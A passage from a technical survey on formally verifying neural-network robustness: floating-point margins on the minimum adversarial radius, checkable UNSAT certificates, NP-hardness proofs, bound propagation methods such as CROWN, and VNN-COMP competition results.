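In a query at a fixed radius, the correct class usually either outscores the others by a clear margin throughout the ball or is clearly outscored somewhere in it. At the minimum adversarial radius ε*, the nearest adversarial input lies on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero and any rounding error can decide the class. A search for ε* therefore leads to the kind of input that Jia and Rinard had to construct.

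The example network shows this at x = −0.4. A computer using 32-bit floating point stores 0.2 and 0.4 as slightly larger values. Exact arithmetic on these stored values gives a score of about −0.000000015, but the computer rounds 5z₂ to 1 and gets exactly 0. If the class changed when s < 0, this input would be adversarial under exact arithmetic but not on the running network.

Small errors in the score hardly change ε* if the score is steep near the boundary. In the example, the slope at the boundary is 5, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in the score shifts the boundary by 2 × 10⁻⁷. Errors can change ε* much more if the score almost reaches zero closer to the original input. Suppose a network's score falls to 10⁻⁷ at distance 0.2, rises again, and first reaches 0 at distance 0.5. Its ε* is 0.5, but an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ could create an adversarial input at distance 0.2.

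Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed is therefore not enough. Jia and Rinard warn that when an existing floating-point verifier reports robustness at 0.1, robustness is not guaranteed at 0.1 or even at 0.09999. In the example just given, an UNSAT answer at 0.49 would not justify a claim of 0.3.

### Reporting ε* with a margin

A margin on the score deals with both cases. Let m be a number that the rounding error in the deployed network's score can't exceed anywhere in the ball being searched. The two ends of the interval for ε* then come from different tests:

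- For the lower end, query the solver with s ≤ m in place of s ≤ 0. If the answer is UNSAT, the exact score is above m throughout the ball, so the computed score stays positive.
- For the upper end, run the deployed network on the inputs that the solver returns, and take the distance of the closest one that it misclassifies.

With m = 0.001, the example network's condition 2 + 5x ≤ 0.001 first holds at x = −0.3998, at distance 0.4998. At x = −0.4002 the exact score is −0.001, so the class changes regardless of rounding. The result to report is that ε* lies between 0.4998 and 0.5002, along with m, the numerical precision, and the software and hardware that run the network. If bisection already gives a wider interval, its lower end still needs a query with the margin.

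Finding a valid m is harder. A standard worst-case bound for a 32-bit sum of n products is roughly n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. For the earlier unit with 784 weights of size 0.5 and an all-white image, the bound is about 0.018, before any later layer magnifies it. A margin of 0.02 would widen the example's interval to between 0.496 and 0.504. Comparing 32-bit and 64-bit runs of the network usually gives a much smaller estimate of the error, but only for the inputs tested.

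The margin covers the network's rounding and leaves the solver's untouched. For that, someone has to check the solver's answers.

### Checking an UNSAT answer

The user can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input that the solver returns. The solver often returns 64-bit numbers, so the user should first convert the input to the format that the network accepts and confirm that it is still within the stated distance. If the class doesn't change, the input may lie too close to the boundary, and asking for s ≤ −m will produce a clearer example.

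When the solver answers UNSAT, it can supply a certificate that lets a much simpler program confirm the result without repeating the search. Each case split in the search becomes a branch in the certificate, and each branch ends in linear inequalities that contradict each other. As in PICID, multiplying these inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them gives a false statement. The certificate stores these multipliers, which Farkas' lemma guarantees exist whenever the inequalities are contradictory.

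Take the example network at radius 0.4, where x lies between −0.3 and 0.5, and split on the second ReLU:

| Second ReLU | Inequalities | Multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | 1 − z₁ ≤ 0 and z₁ ≤ 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1 ≤ 0.5 |
| active | 2 + 5x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0.3 | 1 and 5 | 2 ≤ 1.5 |

Each sum is a false inequality, and the two branches cover every case, so no adversarial input exists. The checker also has to confirm how the inequalities were derived. In the first row, z₁ ≤ 0.5 follows from x ≤ 0.5 by a property of the ReLU that no sum of linear inequalities can express. The second row relies on the first ReLU being inactive when x ≤ −0.2. The certificate records such steps as lemmas, each with its own short proof.

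The multipliers don't have to be exact. If rounding turns the 5 in the second row into 4.99, the sum becomes 2 + 0.01x ≤ 1.497. Because x is at least −0.3, the left side is at least 1.997, and the inequality is still false. A solver can therefore search in floating point, and a checker can then confirm the result in exact arithmetic.

The margin for error shrinks as the radius approaches the minimum, ε*. The two sides of the second row differ by 0.5 at radius 0.4, by 0.05 at 0.49 and by 0.0005 at 0.4999. A multiplier error that is harmless for a small ball can invalidate the certificate for a ball with radius just below ε*.

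### What certificates cost

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates of this kind to Marabou. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, recording them increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. The method produced a certificate in almost all cases.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that recording proofs also means giving up some of Marabou's features, so the real overhead may be higher than 5.7%. Certificates can also become very large, because they grow with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of units (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025).

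The 2025 work on proof minimisation by Isac and colleagues deals with the size. Besides deleting the lemmas that played no part in a contradiction, their program can drop one that did if the contradiction survives without it. In the first row above, for example, the weaker bound z₁ ≤ 0.9 would have been enough, since 1 ≤ 0.9 is also false. These are the averages for the aircraft networks and for an MNIST classifier with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, using the version that looks for savings across the whole proof:

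| Networks | Stored proof steps | Solving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, full proof | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s |
| ACAS Xu, minimised | 53,145 | 288 s | 8 s |
| MNIST, full proof | 49,202 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s |
| MNIST, minimised | 11,550 | 1,406 s | 365 s |

Across all six benchmarks, proof minimisation added 7–20% to solving time and reduced checking time by 30–88%. On the MNIST network, checking a full proof took longer than solving the query, so the reduction in checking time matters more than the 10% added to solving time.

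The method also saves memory. With full proofs, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of their 16 gigabytes, and Marabou finished 123. A simpler version of the method, which only deletes unused lemmas, had no such failures and finished 151. One query either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in Marabou, and a user without certificates would have had no warning of the problem.

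The checker is also a program and can have faults. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's certificates. The checker is written in Imandra, a system for proving theorems about programs, and the paper includes a proof of the version of Farkas' lemma that the checker relies on.

Gokavarapu proposed certificates made entirely of fractions in December 2025. His checker uses exact arithmetic to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that all the variables cancel, and that the remaining statement is false. He proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 of them, however many the solver has generated, so the stored proof for each branch can stay small. But the variables must cancel exactly. The multiplier 4.99 would fail this test, so a floating-point solver's output may need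 correcting before the check. Gokavarapu gives proofs and small worked examples but no running times, so we don't know how long the method would take on a real network.

Checking these certificates does not reveal encoding errors. The certificates also apply only to real arithmetic, so accounting for rounding in the deployed network still requires the margin m or a method that models rounding.

### Verifying the floating-point program

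In principle, an SMT solver could analyse the deployed network's own arithmetic, because SMT-LIB includes a theory of floating-point numbers. Neural network solvers do not use this theory because reasoning with it is too slow. A faster approach is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. This requires knowing the order in which the network's software performs its operations, and switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a less precise chip can invalidate the result.

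Another option, which Jia and Rinard suggest, is to change the network by restricting its weights and the outputs of its units to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, the software can recover each exact result by rounding to the nearest permitted value. Different machines then produce the same results, so a proof about one applies to all. Binarised networks, whose values have only two levels, are the extreme case, but there is far less research on training and verifying them than on ordinary networks.

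Murray leaves the network unchanged and calculates how far rounding can move its scores at any point in the ball. His certifier approves an image only if the correct class's lead exceeds the possible change in the exact scores plus this rounding allowance. He compares the certifier with GPUPoly, a verifier that also allows for floating-point errors. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the tool can certify, first for exact arithmetic and then for a 32-bit network.

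| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

Murray's 32-bit figures use extra measurements from a 64-bit run to tighten the allowance. Without those measurements, the CIFAR-10 figure falls to 16.96%. The comparison between the tools is approximate because they use different norms, and the GPUPoly figures come from a modified version that underestimates rounding error. With 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certificates. Murray's tool takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network.

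Murray's method gives only a lower bound on ε*, which may be far too small because the method relies on a single bound on how fast the scores can change. Its rounding allowance could perhaps supply the margin m for an exact solver, but Murray calculates it for L2 balls. Covering an L∞ ball on MNIST would take an L2 ball with 28 times the radius, which would make the allowance bigger.

Exact methods that model floating point are still limited to small problems. Murray reports that FMIPVerify, a MILP verifier of this kind, has been tried only on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Other researchers translate networks into C code and run general program verifiers on it, but these solve few of the test problems, even for networks with at most 170,000 parameters.

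Murray's guarantee also has limits. He proved the theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the Python program that issues the certificates has no such proof. It issues none for 16-bit networks or for the ones with altered weights. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately in the standard way, but many accelerators combine several operations before rounding or use chip-specific routines.

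## How cost grows with network size, and what is feasible now

The number of activation patterns in a ball can double with every ReLU added to a network. Complexity theory suggests that no method avoids exponential running time on every network. Current verifiers still resolve many queries on networks with millions of weights.

### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that ReLU verification is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can represent any 3-SAT formula. Such a formula is a list of three-part clauses like "p or q or not r", and the problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Nobody knows a method that is fast on all such formulas, and one that was could also be used to quickly solve every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check.

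The translation works like this:

1. Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
3. A clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
4. The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n only if every clause is true.

For "p or q or not r", the third step gives 1 − ReLU(r − p − q), which is 0 only when p and q are false and r is true. The network is about as large as the formula, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

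Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and the translation has to exclude these. Katz and colleagues require ReLU(t − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + t) to lie between 0 and t, where t is a very small number. As printed, this condition excludes nothing, because the expression is 0 at x = 0.5. A different condition repairs the proof, namely

x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0.

The left side equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above that, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

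With this repair, the hard problem is also an ordinary adversarial query. The score s is the sum of ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) over all clauses and x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs, and the starting input has every x at 0.5. Within L∞ radius 0.5, no term is negative, so s is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The query at this radius is therefore SAT exactly when the formula has a solution.

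### Approximating the minimum

Finding a lower bound r that is guaranteed to be reasonably close to ε* is also hard, at least for L1. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no fast algorithm can guarantee that ε*/r is at most (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n ReLUs. Here o(1) is a term that shrinks towards 0 as n grows, and an algorithm is "fast" if its running time is at most a fixed power of the problem's size.

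Their proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. The 3-SAT construction needs only small changes to show the connection. Give each set one input, starting at 0, and replace the clauses with a term for each element,

ReLU(1 − the sum of the inputs for the sets that contain it).

The score reaches 0 only when every input is 0 or 1 and the sets with input 1 cover all the elements. Each of these sets adds 1 to the L1 distance, so the minimum perturbation size equals the number of sets in the smallest cover.

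The permitted error, 0.99 ln n, grows slowly with the network, from 6.8 for 1,000 ReLUs to 9.1 for 10,000. The theorem describes growth, however, and sets no limit for a network of one particular size. Weng and colleagues also show that, under a stronger assumption about the difficulty of 3-SAT, the running time must grow faster than any polynomial.

The two theorems rule out a fast method whose lower bound is guaranteed to be close on every network, but they don't rule out one that usually gives a good lower bound.

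### What the theorems leave open

Worst-case results also don't predict how long a particular query will take. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers answered all 100 queries correctly. 3-SAT is hard in the worst case, but formulas of this size and kind are not hard to solve.

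The number of weights is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. One set of competition networks has up to 67 million weights but only two inputs, and five verifiers solved all 32 of its queries. Another set has two image classifiers, each with about 70,000 weights and 3,072 inputs, and the best verifier solved only 62.5% of its queries.

The two-input networks are easier because a verifier can divide the ball into boxes. Halving each side of a two-dimensional ball ten times gives about a million boxes, and in a small enough box nearly every ReLU has a fixed state. For a 784-pixel image, halving each side just once would give 2^784 boxes, so the verifier has to split on ReLUs instead.

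### Unstable ReLUs

The number of unstable ReLUs, those whose bounds don't determine whether they are active or inactive, predicts solving time better than the total number of ReLUs. If k ReLUs are unstable within a perturbation ball, the solver has at most 2^k combinations of states to check, however many stable ReLUs the network contains.

The first factor is the radius, because a larger radius can make more ReLUs unstable. In the example network, the first ReLU becomes unstable when the radius exceeds 0.1, and the second when it exceeds 0.3. This is consistent with the steep rise in proof time that Katz and colleagues measured on the aircraft networks.

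Depth also matters. Suppose that every unit has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1 and that each input to the network can vary over an interval of width 0.02. Interval arithmetic then gives the input of each first-layer ReLU an interval of width 0.2. If those ReLUs are all active, the width is 2 in the second layer and 20 in the third, where the interval probably includes 0 for most units.

The third cause is that the bounds are usually much wider than the true ranges, so some ReLUs that never change state in the ball still count as unstable.

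The competition's Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of instability. Its authors, Li and Nguyen, rewrite a network so that stable units become unstable while the function it computes stays the same. One way to do this is to replace an active unit's output a with

ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(1 − a) + 1.

This equals a for every a, but both new ReLUs change state at a = 1. The Relusplitter set modifies existing networks, including the aircraft networks, on which three verifiers solved every query in 2025. On the modified networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the queries and no other verifier solved more than 35%. Some of the other original networks were harder than the aircraft networks, so the new ReLUs don't explain the whole drop.

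Even with the same number of unstable ReLUs, a query becomes harder as the radius approaches ε*. In the example network, the lowest score in the ball is 0.5 at radius 0.4, 0.05 at 0.49 and 0 at 0.5. A relaxation that puts the score 0.1 too low still proves radius 0.4 safe, but at 0.49 the solver has to split. Above 0.5 no proof of safety exists, so the solver keeps splitting until it finds an adversarial input or runs out of time. Running an attack first often avoids this.

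### Cheap lower bounds from bound propagation

Some methods give up completeness and never split. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin is an early example. For each unstable ReLU with input a between l and u, it uses two parallel lines:

u·a/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Fast-Lin substitutes these lines into the score, working backwards from the last layer, until only a linear function of the network's input remains. Within the ball, this function never exceeds the true score. Its minimum is easy to calculate, and if that minimum is positive, the ball contains no adversarial input. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". Bisection over the radius then finds the largest ball that the method can certify, and the radius of that ball is a lower bound on ε*.

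At radius 0.45, the example network's upper lines give

s ≥ 0.328 + 0.222x.

The right side is 0.35 at the original input, x = 0.1, and a change of 0.45 can lower it by at most 0.1, so the score is at least 0.25. With many inputs, the right side can fall within an L∞ ball by at most the radius times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. For an L2 ball, the limit is the radius times the Euclidean norm of the coefficients. Bound propagation can therefore handle L2 directly, unlike a solver for linear arithmetic.

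On this network, an attack and two bounding methods give these brackets for ε*:

| Source of the lower bound | Lower bound | Upper bound from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each unit | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Linear functions, as in Fast-Lin | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The linear bound equals the true minimum because both ReLUs have negative coefficients in this score. The score is therefore concave, and its minimum is at an end of the ball, where the upper lines are exact. The attack gives the looser of the two bounds.

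In real networks, most of the bracket's width usually seems to come from the lower bound. On small networks, the exact minima that Weng and colleagues obtained with Reluplex were two to three times as large as their lower bounds. If ε* is 0.05, such a bound would be between about 0.017 and 0.025. The pool of attacks that Marro and Lombardi ran on MNIST overshot the minimum by 4.1% on average, which would put the upper end at about 0.052. The two studies used different networks, but the difference in scale is large enough to support the comparison.

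In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues similarly compared lower bounds with the exact minima from MIPVerify. The best bounds then available were well below the minimum on every network they tried, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

Weng and colleagues report that their methods, which bound the minimum perturbation instead of computing it exactly, were more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. The methods handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 ReLUs in tens of seconds on a single processor core. Exact minima weren't available at that size, so the researchers compared their bounds with the slower bounds from linear programming. The difference was usually around 10% and at most 35%.

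CROWN, a later method, chooses the lower line for each ReLU separately. Any line αa with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU's graph, so every choice gives a valid bound, though some are much tighter than others. Its extension, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the score. Attacks use the same kind of search, but here a poor result only loosens the bound, which remains valid.

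An attack and a bounding method are enough for a usable verifier. Kaulen entered SuperSimple as a baseline in 2026. It runs PGD to look for an adversarial input, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN to prove that there is none. It never splits the problem into cases, and it ran without a GPU. Ladner and colleagues list it ninth of thirteen tools, though the ranking also depends on how many benchmarks each tool could run.

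### Who leads the competition

In VNN-COMP, each query has a network, a set of permitted inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers run the tools on cloud computers that cost the same, and most teams choose one with a GPU.

α,β-CROWN, which splits on ReLUs and uses α-CROWN for its bounds, has won every year since 2021. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reports its fourth consecutive victory, and it won again in 2025 and 2026. In 2025 NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT, which computes ranges of possible outputs, came third. In 2026 a new tool called Vibecheck took second place, ahead of PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Independent checks of its UNSAT answers would be particularly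 valuable for that reason.

Marabou is not among the ranked tools in either year. Its team contributed only a benchmark, on which three other verifiers solved all 72 queries in 2025. The other evidence on Marabou is unfavourable, though its absence from the rankings does not show that it would have done badly. On the aircraft networks, the proof-recording version that Isac and colleagues tested solved 127 of 180 queries with a limit of 90 minutes per query. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 queries on those networks within a limit of 116 seconds. Different hardware and the extra work of recording proofs may explain part of the gap.

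In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the main part of the competition, or 95%. But 1,080 of these queries were about a set of tiny networks for classifying sentences. The results on individual benchmarks, including one from outside the main part, give a better idea of what is feasible:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
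| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 100% | 99.1% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 87.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 62.5% | 33.5% |

The last three rows understate what the tools can do on typical images, because the α,β-CROWN team left out images that simple bound propagation could certify. For the transformers, which contain nonlinear functions besides ReLUs, the team also removed images that PGD could attack successfully. The remaining queries used an L∞ radius of 1/255, or one brightness level.

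Other results look better than they are. On one set of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house-number classifiers with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved 85% of the queries, but 131 of its 153 answers were counterexamples. It proved only 22 of the 49 queries for which it found no counterexample.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million weights. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries on it, but some of them allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. These results therefore don't show that the network can be verified at the usual radii.

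### Wrong proofs that still scored

A high share of solved queries is useful only if the answers are right. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the tool NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 queries and received the highest score. One of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. When the organisers rescored the results, accepting counterexamples within a rounding tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV's score fell to zero.

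SoundnessBench is a more direct test. Its designers hid a counterexample in each of the 50 queries used in 2025, so any reported proof is probably due to a fault in the verifier. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18, and all of them were scored as correct. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team designed the benchmark. In a bisection, one such false proof would raise the lower bound above the true minimum, and every later step would search the wrong interval.

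Kaulen and colleagues suggest scoring such benchmarks against known answers in future, and name compulsory UNSAT certificates as a longer-term goal. For 2026, the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now satisfy the original limits exactly. A counterexample that meets the output condition to within 10⁻⁴ earns full points, but it can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets that condition exactly in a fixed reference environment.

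### Why GPU branch and bound overtook simplex

Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on bound propagation on a GPU combined with branch and bound. In α,β-CROWN, the search goes roughly as follows:

1. Propagate linear bounds through the network and improve them with α-CROWN.
2. If the lowest possible score is still not positive, choose an unstable ReLU and split on it.
3. Calculate bounds for many of the resulting branches at the same time. A method called β-CROWN takes each split into account by giving it a non-negative multiplier, which gradient ascent also adjusts.
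4. Discard every branch whose lowest possible score is positive, and split the others again.

For difficult queries it also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove part of the relaxation without removing any true solution. On small networks it can pass the bounds from α-CROWN to a MILP solver.

Bound propagation is probably faster than simplex because more of its work can be done in parallel. Each simplex pivot depends on the result of the last. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix multiplications that use the same weights for every branch, and GPUs are built to do many of these at once. A bound from propagation may be looser than one from a full linear program, which means more branches, but each branch takes far less computation. The search for good slopes and multipliers can also stop at any time, because every permitted choice gives a valid bound.

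GPUs are only part of the explanation. PyRAT finished third in 2025 on a machine without a GPU, and nnenum solved all the aircraft queries on the same kind of machine. But PyRAT was well behind the two leading tools on the photographs, which have many more inputs.

NeuralSAT still uses the DPLL(T) design from SMT solving, but it relies on fast bounds where Reluplex relied on simplex. Its results suggest that the weak point of earlier SMT solvers was the theory solver rather than the logical search.

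### Timeouts on robustly trained networks

Even the leading verifier leaves many queries open on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. For a new 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results as percentages of the images:

| Images and L∞ radius | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
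|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

These results don't show whether the standard or the wide network is more robust at radius 2/255. The true share of robust images is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide one. The lower figures count only the images proved robust, while the upper figures also include those that timed out, since some of them may be robust too.

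The CIFAR-10 networks trained for the larger radius had fewer timeouts, although a larger ball normally makes a query harder. Training for a larger radius probably leaves fewer unstable ReLUs, but it also makes the network much less accurate.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds. These alone took about 35 days of computing time.

### A fixed radius is easier than the minimum

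The competition's robustness queries fix the radius in advance. If the nearest adversarial input is well outside the ball, a rough bound can be enough for a proof, and if it is well inside, an attack will often find it. These methods help only early in a search for ε*, because bisection moves the radius towards ε*, where neither works.

Solvers have been correspondingly less successful at finding the minimum perturbation. Marabou completed fewer than a fifth of the MNIST searches that Elsaleh and colleagues ran in 2026. MIPVerify completed most of Marro and Lombardi's searches, but only on networks with at most 1,800 ReLUs.

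A GPU verifier can replace the solver in a bisection. A typical MNIST search needs about six queries, so with the competition's limit of 100 seconds per query, it would take at most about ten minutes per image, though some of the last queries would probably time out.

The following table compares the methods. The times come from different years and hardware, so only large differences between them mean much.

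| Method | What it establishes | Reported time | Large network tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attack | Upper bound on ε* | 9–12 s per CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet classifiers | Cinà and colleagues, 2024 |
| Bound propagation without splitting | Lower bound on ε*, possibly far too small | Tens of seconds on one processor core | Seven layers, over 10,000 ReLUs | Weng and colleagues, 2018 |
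| GPU branch and bound at a fixed radius | Lower bound after a proof, upper bound after a counterexample | Limit of 100 s for most image queries | VGG-16, 138 million weights, some queries with few changed pixels | Kaulen and colleagues, 2025 |
| Exact search for the minimum with MILP | ε* itself, if the search finishes | Up to 7,200 s per image, with 12–16% unfinished | 1,800 ReLUs | Marro and Lombardi, 2023 |
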